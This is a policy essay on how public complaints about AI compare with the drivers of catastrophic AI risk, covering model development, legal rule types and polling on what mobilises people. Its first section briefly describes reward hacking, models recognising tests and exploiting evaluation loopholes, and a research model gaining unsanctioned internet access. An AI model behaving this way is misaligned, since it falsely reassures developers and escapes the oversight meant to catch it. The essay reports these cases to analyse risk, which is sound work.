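# Public grievances about AI and the drivers of catastrophic AI risk

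## What drives catastrophic AI risk, and where a law can act on it

Public grievances about AI are the complaints people express in polls, protests and votes: lost jobs, deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people), harm to children who talk to chatbots, and data centers that raise electricity bills. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, human extinction, or harm on a similar scale. Legislators have responded to many grievances with laws and bills. Whether these also make a catastrophe less likely depends on where the danger comes from. A good deal of it comes from how a few companies train, guard and use their most capable models, often before anyone outside those companies can buy them.

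A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. A driver of risk is a condition that makes catastrophe more likely, such as weak security or fast capability growth. Drivers arise at different stages of a model's development and use, and laws also apply at different stages.

### From chips to users

Building a frontier model requires compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from chips in large data centers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes how developers pre-train a model. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes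 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The chips, data and staff for a leading system built from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained model is stored as a file of weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

Post-training then makes the raw model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. This matters for any law that identifies dangerous models by the compute used to train them.

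Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They can then deploy it internally, which means using it themselves, including for AI research, before or without public release. Next, the developer releases the model, either through an app or paid connection that it controls or as open weights that anyone can download. People then use the model while the developer monitors and updates it. In practice, these stages overlap. Outsiders can see the last two stages fairly well and the earlier ones poorly, and Bengio and colleagues single out internally deployed systems as something the public and policymakers know little about.

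### Where the drivers enter

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational accidents and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. Most later lists are based on this one or resemble it. With evidence from the past two years, we can say more precisely at what stage each danger begins.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people with access to a model. A model gains the ability to help with an attack during training, and the developer can discover that ability by testing the model before release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the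 vulnerabilities in real software. Cyber capability has since advanced. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its own safety framework.

A misaligned model acts against the intent of its developer or user even though nobody is misusing it. The problem begins in training. Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score that is only a proxy for what the developer wants. One agent, trained to win boat races in a game, learned to circle forever and hit the same targets for points without finishing the course. The same gap is more serious in a system that can plan, write code and use a network. The worst case is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control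 with no clear way to regain it. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result falsely reassures developers at the stage when they are supposed to catch misalignment.

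A third driver is AI that speeds up AI research. It acts at internal deployment and feeds back to the start of the path, because the model helps to build its successor. The closest outside look at this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave METR unusual access. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably driven much of the 1.9-fold speedup in benchmark progress but had no decisive evidence. METR also estimated more broadly that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026),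 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used those figures to conclude that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Even the one who expected it soonest had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

The forecast relies heavily on a single assessment, which outsiders cannot check because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its rivals move faster.

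Theft and open release both give others access to a model's weights. A thief can take the weights at any time once they exist, so this risk starts in training and never quite ends. Developers choose open release, and it benefits researchers and companies that cannot afford to train their own models. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall open weights, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that nobody monitors what they do afterwards. Even if the weights stay secret, others can copy some of a model's ability once it is on sale. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

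Competitive pressure acts at several points on the path. It shortens testing, rewards early internal use and, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate, gives companies a reason to keep the most useful safety evidence to themselves. A careful developer that delays may fall behind its competitors.

### Two signals from autumn 2026

On November 20, 2026 METR published its newest measurements of "time horizons", which rate AI agents by the difficulty of the tasks they can do and count difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR usually takes the average time of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times over. For each agent METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time t, roughly

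P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, and h is the time horizon. It is a measure of difficulty, and people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, whereas Bengio and colleagues had cited roughly seven months in February. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the slower one. If that pace held and a bill took two years to get from first draft to enforcement, models' horizons would be about a hundred times longer when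 it was enforced than when it was drafted.

METR measured public models here, so applying its results to risk before release requires a small inference. Each model existed inside a company before it went on sale, and most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, the skills that matter for automating AI research and breaking into computers.

How well these figures reflect AI's performance on real work is disputed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and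 Google staff use AI, and found the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. Some of METR's own results also suggest that the horizons overstate performance on real work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

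A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. If real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark ones, Naam's correction would delay the trend by only that long. Naam argues that real-world horizons grow more slowly, in which case the gap keeps widening. The trend on checkable tasks looks solid, but extending it to automated research, which needs judgment about what is worth trying, looks much less certain.

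The other signal is an incident at OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's November 2026 account of its safeguards. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the company decided to end internet access during frontier training after a series of incidents. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and from there to release. The incident occurred without anyone buying or misusing a product. The new safeguards are company policy, so OpenAI can change them.

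### The view that risk lies in deployment

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, instead describes AI's benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". Their argument starts from how slowly organisations adopt new tools. Factories had electric dynamos for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their factories around them. The lag is longer still where errors have serious consequences. A business or hospital will want to see a system handle minor tasks reliably before giving it major ones, and a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at that stage.

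Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the context to detect misuse. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They therefore place the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters and browser protections against phishing, and in screening purchases of biological materials. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

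If this is right, the mismatch between public grievances and catastrophic risk is much smaller. People complain about AI in use, and if the danger also lies in use, then laws on AI services and particular industries regulate roughly the right things, and a legislature that responds to its voters is not neglecting much. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and rank systemic harms such as job losses, inequality and the erosion of trust above the catastrophic scenarios. Some gap would remain, since few people campaign for better screening of DNA orders. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements on development, as an exception to their preference for regulating use.

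Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on internal deployment. Hospitals, factories and law firms adopt AI slowly, but a frontier developer can use its own systems first, with no buyer to persuade and staff who know them better than anyone. The idea that a system gains access step by step as it proves reliable also fits poorly with a research model that gained internet access during development. However, OpenAI noticed, stopped and changed its procedures, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of ordinary engineering, and they predicted that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually. Their case is persuasive for outsiders' misuse of released products, but much less so for what happens inside the laboratories, where the evidence is newer and harder to see.

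### Four kinds of rule, five questions

Laws on AI fall into four kinds, according to what they regulate. An output rule, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes, forbids certain content or requires its removal, whatever model made it. A product rule, such as one for chatbots that children use, governs how a company designs, sells or offers an AI service to certain users. A model rule, such as California's SB 53, puts duties on a model's developer because of the model's capability, cost or training compute. A compute rule limits or sets conditions on the chips, power or data centers that AI runs on. Local limits on data centers are compute rules even when their supporters care only about the electricity bill.

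The kinds of rules differ in how far back their duties extend from what users see, through release and training, to compute. Output rules apply when people use a system. Product rules apply both then and at release, and they can help prevent misuse if they require a company to keep safeguards on the service it sells. Model rules can cover testing, training and internal deployment. Compute rules apply earliest, but they are imprecise because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a weather forecast.

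Two model rules can differ more from each other than either does from a product rule, so a law's label alone is not enough to show what the law does. Answering five questions helps establish that.

1. What triggers the law? It might be a piece of content, a sale, a user's age, a quantity of compute or a dangerous capability. Compute is easy to count, but a threshold on training compute can miss a model that owes its ability to longer computation at the time of use. A capability trigger is closer to the danger and depends on tests that the model may recognise as tests.
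2. Who bears the duty? A shop that rents a chatbot from a frontier developer can add warnings and age checks. It cannot retrain the model or guard the weights.
3. Does the law apply before release? A duty to remove content within two days of a complaint starts when the harm has already occurred, and for some harms that is good enough. A stolen or open-weight model cannot be taken back in the same way.
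4. Does it cover internal deployment? This needs asking separately. A law can demand thorough tests before release and still leave a company free to run an untested model in its own laboratory for a year.
5. What does a breach cost the developer? The figure to compare it with is what the developer gains. A fine of $1 million is less than 1% of the hundreds of millions that a leading system costs, and a company in a close race might pay it gladly for a few weeks' lead. An order to stop training is another matter.

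### A dangerous model that nobody outside can use

Suppose a company's own tests show that a model it has trained could break into the control systems of a power grid. The company decides not to sell the model, but a few hundred researchers use it every day to write code, run experiments and design the next one. The weights are stored on the company's servers. Four of the drivers are present at once: misalignment, the speeding up of research, theft, and pressure from competitors.

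| Kind of rule | Does it apply? | Who would owe the duty | What a breach would cost this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rule | No, unless forbidden content gets out | Whoever makes, posts or hosts the content | Nothing |
| Product rule | No, since the company offers no service | The seller of a service | Nothing until a later model goes on sale |
| Model rule | Yes, if training compute or capability triggers it; often no, if release does | The developer | Whatever the law sets, from a small fine to a halt |
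| Compute rule | Yes, when the company buys chips, draws power or builds under the rule | The chip seller, the data center's operator or the developer | Delay, a lost permit or a lost license |

This case depends mostly on the wording of the model rule. If the rule requires a safety report "before making a model available to the public", the company doesn't have to file one while it uses the model only internally, even if the test results are alarming. If the duty begins when training passes a certain amount of compute, the company must file the report before its researchers start using the model. A law can also treat internal use as a form of deployment and require the same tests for it. Even then, someone outside the company has to know that the model exists. The company holds the test results, so the other duties may have no effect unless the law requires it to disclose those results or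 protects employees who do.

Compute rules apply to a company whether or not it releases a model, but only when it needs new computing capacity. A halt on permits for new data centers would leave existing clusters running. It might delay the next model, which could need more chips, regardless of whether that model was safe. A license for large computing clusters could carry conditions on security and reporting, and would then work much like a rule on the models themselves.

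Ordinary law still applies throughout. If the model escaped and damaged a utility's network, the utility could sue, and a large enough judgment might make other developers more careful. But this remedy comes only after the damage, and a catastrophe on the scale at issue could leave no one to sue and no defendant able to pay.

If a thief copies a model's weights, criminal law applies to the thief but can be enforced only if someone finds them. Output rules apply to anything forbidden that the thief publishes. Only two kinds of AI rule could have made the theft harder: a model rule requiring the developer to secure the weights, or a compute rule making such security a condition of running the data center.

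## What people object to in AI, and what they act on

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and want more regulation of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In March, Quinnipiac University's telephone poll of 1,397 adults, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 citizens, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% thought so, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

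These numbers are too general to draft a bill from. Someone who thinks the government has done too little may be thinking of faked videos, power bills or chatbots that talk to teenagers, and each of these calls for a different kind of rule. Probably few are thinking of a model that a company uses only internally. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 67% also said they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

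We need to know which harms people name and which they act on to see where the pressure for laws comes from. Political scientists call an issue salient when it comes readily to mind and affects how people vote or act. An issue can worry nearly everyone and still have low salience. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

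### What worries people

Wording can change a poll result by ten points or more, so the table summarizes each question's wording. All of these polls are from early 2026.

| Grievance | Pollster and dates | Who answered | Question, in outline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in general | Quinnipiac University, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Will AI increase or decrease the number of job opportunities, or make little difference? | 70% decrease |
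| Own job | Quinnipiac University | 800 employed adults | How concerned are you that AI may make your job obsolete? | 30% very or somewhat |
| Own job or hours | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20 | Employed people among 1,330 citizens | How worried are you about losing your job or some of your hours because of AI? | 41% very or somewhat |
| Privacy | Gottfried and colleagues, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | Will more use of AI make your personal information more secure, less secure or neither? | 71% less secure |
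| Education | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm or more good in education? | 64% more harm |
| Faked political ads | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | How should the federal government handle AI-generated images or audio in political ads? | 45% require disclosure, 38% ban |
| Local data center | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | Do you support or oppose an AI data center in your community? | 65% oppose, 24% support |
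| Local data center | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 citizens | Do you support or oppose new data centers in your area, or are you neutral? | 49% oppose, 21% support, 30% neutral |

Job loss is the most familiar complaint, and most people who raise it are talking about other people's jobs. More than twice as many Quinnipiac respondents expected a worse labor market as feared for their own jobs. Both figures had risen within a year, from 56% and 21% respectively. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Annenberg's higher figure for personal worry is probably partly due to its wording, since a cut in hours is less severe and more likely than a job becoming obsolete.

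Privacy gets much less attention from campaigners, yet as many people expect AI to harm privacy as expect it to harm jobs. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported a June survey of 2,055 UK adults in which 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI. The most common reason, at 29%, was concern about data privacy, security and compliance. People who act on this concern by using AI less, for example by no longer pasting documents into a chatbot, don't bring it to legislators' attention.

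The large American polls of 2026 covered children less, and Quinnipiac's question about education came closest. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Among the public as a whole, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than its effect on jobs (57%). The survey took place before the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose death became the best-known case of its kind.

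83% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted political ads to be either banned from using AI-generated material or required to disclose it, while 11% wanted no regulation. Although 28% had shared a video and later learned that it was AI-generated, 56% were confident that they could tell a fake from a real recording.

Of the public's common worries about AI, hacking is by far the closest to the drivers of catastrophic risk. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That was more than the 65% who saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and more than twice the share who saw a high risk of human extinction. Frontier developers also warn about AI's ability to break into computers and test for it before release, though respondents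 may well have been picturing something smaller, such as a stolen bank password.

Opposition to data centers has grown faster than any other grievance. The 16-point gap between Quinnipiac's and Annenberg's estimates of it may not reflect a real disagreement, because Annenberg offered a neutral answer and almost a third of respondents chose it. A change over time is easier to trust when one pollster repeats the same question, as Politico's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) did with the polling company PF Global. The share of Americans who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. The Associated Press, in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (2026), reported a similar shift in September.

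Quinnipiac also asked the opponents why, listing only three reasons. Electricity costs were part of the reason for 72%, water use for 64% and noise for 41%. Because the list did not include dislike of what companies will train in a data center, we can't tell from the poll how much local opposition is opposition to frontier AI.

The mood outside the United States is similar. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported that 48% of the British public would rather avoid AI and that 69% of workers were worried about the economic effects of job losses. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 UK adults, found an overwhelming preference for more active regulation. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about jobs, considerable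 demand for government action and little factual knowledge of AI. They set out to explain why AI had not yet become a strongly polarizing issue, even though so many people expect it to disrupt their economies.

### Votes and campaign ads

Data centers were becoming a voting issue by autumn. In January, according to Politico, a candidate who supported building them had a slight advantage. By October, 41% of respondents said they would be less likely to vote for a Republican who backed a data center nearby, and 39% said the same of a Democrat. But people are poor judges of what will decide their own vote, and 46% did not know where their House candidate stood on the issue.

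Campaign ads are better evidence than survey answers. They show what strategists believed would move voters, and because ads cost money, strategists have stronger reasons than survey respondents to get it right. Politico, using figures from the tracking firm AdImpact, counted 579 ads about data centers in the closest House, Senate and governors' races. Virtually all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them.

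### Two experiments on what makes people act

A randomized trial can separate the effect of a grievance from other differences between the people who hold it, which polls and ads cannot do. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published such a trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. In an earlier funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to split the sample into eight conditions, present different AI harms to different groups, and measure both what people intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

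The lab turned its measures of willingness to act into an index from 0 to 100. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the main scores. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, followed by job losses at 58, harms to relationships at 38, and human extinction at 14. These scores are best read as a ranking. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on extinction, and the gap between 58 and 100 does not measure how many more people would turn up to a meeting.

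The petition is the most concrete result. By the end of the study, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. So a short text about AI harms can be followed by action, at least action that costs a click. But the figure pools everyone in the trial, whichever harm they read about, so it cannot tell us which harm produced the signatures. Differences between harms would also have to be fairly large to show up. If the final trial kept eight groups of equal size, each had about 433 people. With a share p of about 0.26 signing, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly

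1.96 × √(2 × p(1 − p) / 433) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points. A harm that raised signatures from 24% to 28% would be hard to tell from chance.

The lab's work also shows that the most alarming harm need not be the most mobilizing one. Environmental harms came top in the index, but the lab found that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter sympathetic to the protests. The index therefore does not support the newsletter's conclusion, drawn from that finding, that warfare was the issue most likely to set off a movement. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. Concern for other people and a sense that the harm was arriving now also predicted it. These are correlations within the sample, and angry people may simply be more active, whatever they have just read.

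Trippenbach and colleagues ran a different kind of test in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times and could not rate them all highly. A message scored above zero if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

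Jobs came first and children second. Messages about children also varied least in how well they did, so their phrasing hardly mattered. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. Some theme has to come last in a forced choice, even if all six would persuade people on their own. The test therefore shows only that people found talk of extinction less compelling than the alternatives.

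### Why the experiments disagree about jobs

Jobs ranked first in the American study and well behind the environment in the British one. Most of this difference arises because the American study, by Trippenbach and colleagues, didn't offer people a message about the environment. Britons caring less about work can't explain it, since seven in ten British workers are worried about job losses. In both studies, jobs ranked far ahead of extinction.

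The tasks also differed. Being willing to act demands more of people than picking the best of four sentences. A sentence about jobs has an obvious advantage when people only have to pick one, because nearly everyone has a job, wants one or depends on somebody who does. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups suggest why jobs might do worse when the measure is willingness to act. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to protect their position or to retrain, which is a response to AI but not a political one.

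News and local conditions probably account for some of the rest. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the strength of the jobs theme partly to inflation and the cost of living in the United States. The British trial overlapped with a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that had produced sexualised fake images of real people, and anger about child safety surged in the written answers during the week when the scandal peaked. The trial might have ranked the harms differently in another month. I would put more weight on the low place of extinction, because both studies found it despite differing in country, method and season.

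### Counting the crowds

Campaigners often illustrate the gap by comparing crowds. The LessWrong essay compares about 300 people at an extinction-risk march in London in February 2026 with "hundreds of thousands" organising against local data centers, but both sides of the comparison need correcting.

*'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, Transformer's report from the London march, estimated that 300 people were there at its peak. The organisers counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. It was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. An earlier protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier development, had drawn about 60 people, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. But the London march was about much more than extinction risk. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies to decide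 how AI develops, and the marchers included illustrators angry about copying and people worried about water use. Transformer's reporter found that the environment was one of the most prominent subjects there. The number who would have come for extinction risk alone must be smaller than 300, but nobody knows by how much.

The essay gives no count to support its figure of hundreds of thousands. Its best example is a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures and, according to the essay, stopped the project. That is a remarkable number for a small town, but signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through London for a day in February. A fair comparison would compare marchers with people who sat through a planning hearing, or one petition with another.

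Local fights have produced results. The Contentious Politics of AI Network listed planning refusals in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Edinburgh within about two months, and in Edinburgh the city's own planners had recommended approval. No protest about extinction has stopped a training run. Local fights very likely do mobilize more people, but the popular ratio of crowd sizes is not worth repeating as evidence for this. The better evidence is the number of places involved and what the opponents won.

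### Why nearby harms bring people out

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological explanations. People remember and engage with information better when it relates to themselves (the self-reference effect). People judge how common a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind. They underestimate exponential growth, so they find forecasts of fast AI progress unrealistic. They also avoid reminders of their own death.

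The last of these, that thoughts of death drive people away, seems the weakest to me. If it were true, stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots ought to repel people too, yet those stories made people look for a political answer. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 when the press covered the suicides. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved opinion although it was about mass death. They explain its effect by saying that viewers had Hiroshima and the Second World War to refer to. That is a good answer, but it relies on familiarity and leaves little for the fear of death to explain. The message experiment didn't test any of these effects, because it measured people's preferences and not the reasons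 for them.

Data centers are also easier to oppose than extinction risk for practical reasons that psychology doesn't cover. When a company applies to build one outside a town, the application names the company and the site. A planning board must decide by a certain date, residents can attend the meeting, and the board can refuse. The people with the most to lose live near each other and can travel to the hearing together. Someone who fears extinction has none of these advantages. No public body holds a hearing on whether a developer may begin its next training run, and if one company stopped, a competitor could carry on.

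Job losses fall between the two. A graduate who never gets an interview usually can't tell whether AI was the reason, and has no meeting to attend. By contrast, about 15,000 unionised nurses went on strike in New York in January and February 2026 with AI among their demands, and according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network they won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time. That is thirty times the highest count for the London march. Nurses usually strike over pay and staffing, so AI can't account for most of the turnout. But the strike shows that worries about work can lead to action when workers have an employer to bargain with and an organisation that already knows how to run a strike.

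Extinction-risk protests may draw small crowds partly because safety campaigners have made little effort to recruit the public, working mostly inside governments and AI companies. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, gives another reason: people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Better organisation would probably bring larger crowds, but it is unlikely to close the whole gap, because extinction still came last in the British trial, which did not rely on a campaign group to find participants.

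## Whether the public underweights catastrophic risk

Campaigners for AI safety often complain that the public underweights catastrophic risk. Extinction ranked low in the mobilization experiments, which seems to support them, but people can believe in a danger without acting on it. "Underweights" can mean at least four things: people think a catastrophe is unlikely, they give it low priority, they rarely think of it unprompted, or they do not vote or act on it.

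To say that people think or do too little about catastrophic risk, we also need a benchmark, and the benchmark differs for each claim.

| Claim | A question that tests it | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| People think catastrophe improbable | How likely is it, in percent? | Experts' estimates |
| People give it low priority | Which of these problems should come first? | How likely and how bad it is, and how much anyone can do about it |
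| People rarely think of it unprompted | What might cause human extinction? (no list of answers) | How often people name other dangers that experts take as seriously |
| People do not vote or act on it | Which issues matter most to you? | What someone who believed in the risk could usefully do |

Whether the public gives catastrophic risk too low a priority is the most contentious question, because the answer depends on moral views as well as facts. Two people who agree that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity can disagree about whether preventing that matters more than curing the sick today.

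### Experts do not agree either

AI researchers are the obvious group to compare with the public on how likely a catastrophe is. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

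Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two camps among 111 AI experts. One camp sees AI as a tool and tends to think that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. Individual researchers' estimates of P(doom) range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). The least concerned experts also knew the least about safety research. Reading it might make them more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read it. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed took part.

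Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8% of experts, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Even that top figure is only about twice the 12.5% expected if the experts had chosen at random.

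Nearly everyone is too calm by Yampolskiy's standard, while LeCun's implies that nearly everyone who worries is wrong. The researchers' median of 5% is probably the least bad single benchmark, though they answered in 2023 and might answer differently after three years of fast progress.

### How likely people think extinction is

The best evidence on the public's own estimates comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, run between July 2022 and March 2024. The median American put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, although the difference could be due to chance. A panel of 80 specialists in extinction risk had given a median of 6%.

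Those figures cover extinction from any cause. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%. The most common answer was only about 1%, so many people do dismiss the danger, but the median was three times that of the AI researchers.

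A 15% chance from AI alone is inconsistent with a 5% chance from all causes together. The surveys had different participants, but a more likely explanation is that people don't have a settled probability in mind. A question that names a cause gives them a story to judge, and a story can seem more likely than an outcome with no stated cause. One of Coleman and colleagues' experiments shows how easily people's estimates change. Participants who had just spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to weigh probabilities against consequences gave a median of 5%, compared with 12% among those who had no such lesson.

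Polls that take answers in words instead of numbers give equally unstable results. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters about eight months later, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Public opinion probably did not shift that much in between. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and "destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct". In September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Someone who puts the chance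 at 5% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely.

The public's estimates of the probability of catastrophe are no lower than the median expert's, so this evidence does not support the claim that the public thinks catastrophe improbable by that standard. The estimates are too unreliable to show that the public has the probability right.

### Worry before and after September 2026

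Worry is easier to track over time because the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but YouGov (2025) reported that it rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025.

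In September 2026, researchers from the leading companies issued a series of public warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

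Some of the gap between 43% and 73% must come from the wording, since people can worry about a "potential threat" without expecting the end of the human race. The warnings probably explain some of it too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read articles about severe dangers from AI, and one session of reading shifted their views substantially. Such a shift may not last, since YouGov's lower figures in 2024 suggest that worry can fade.

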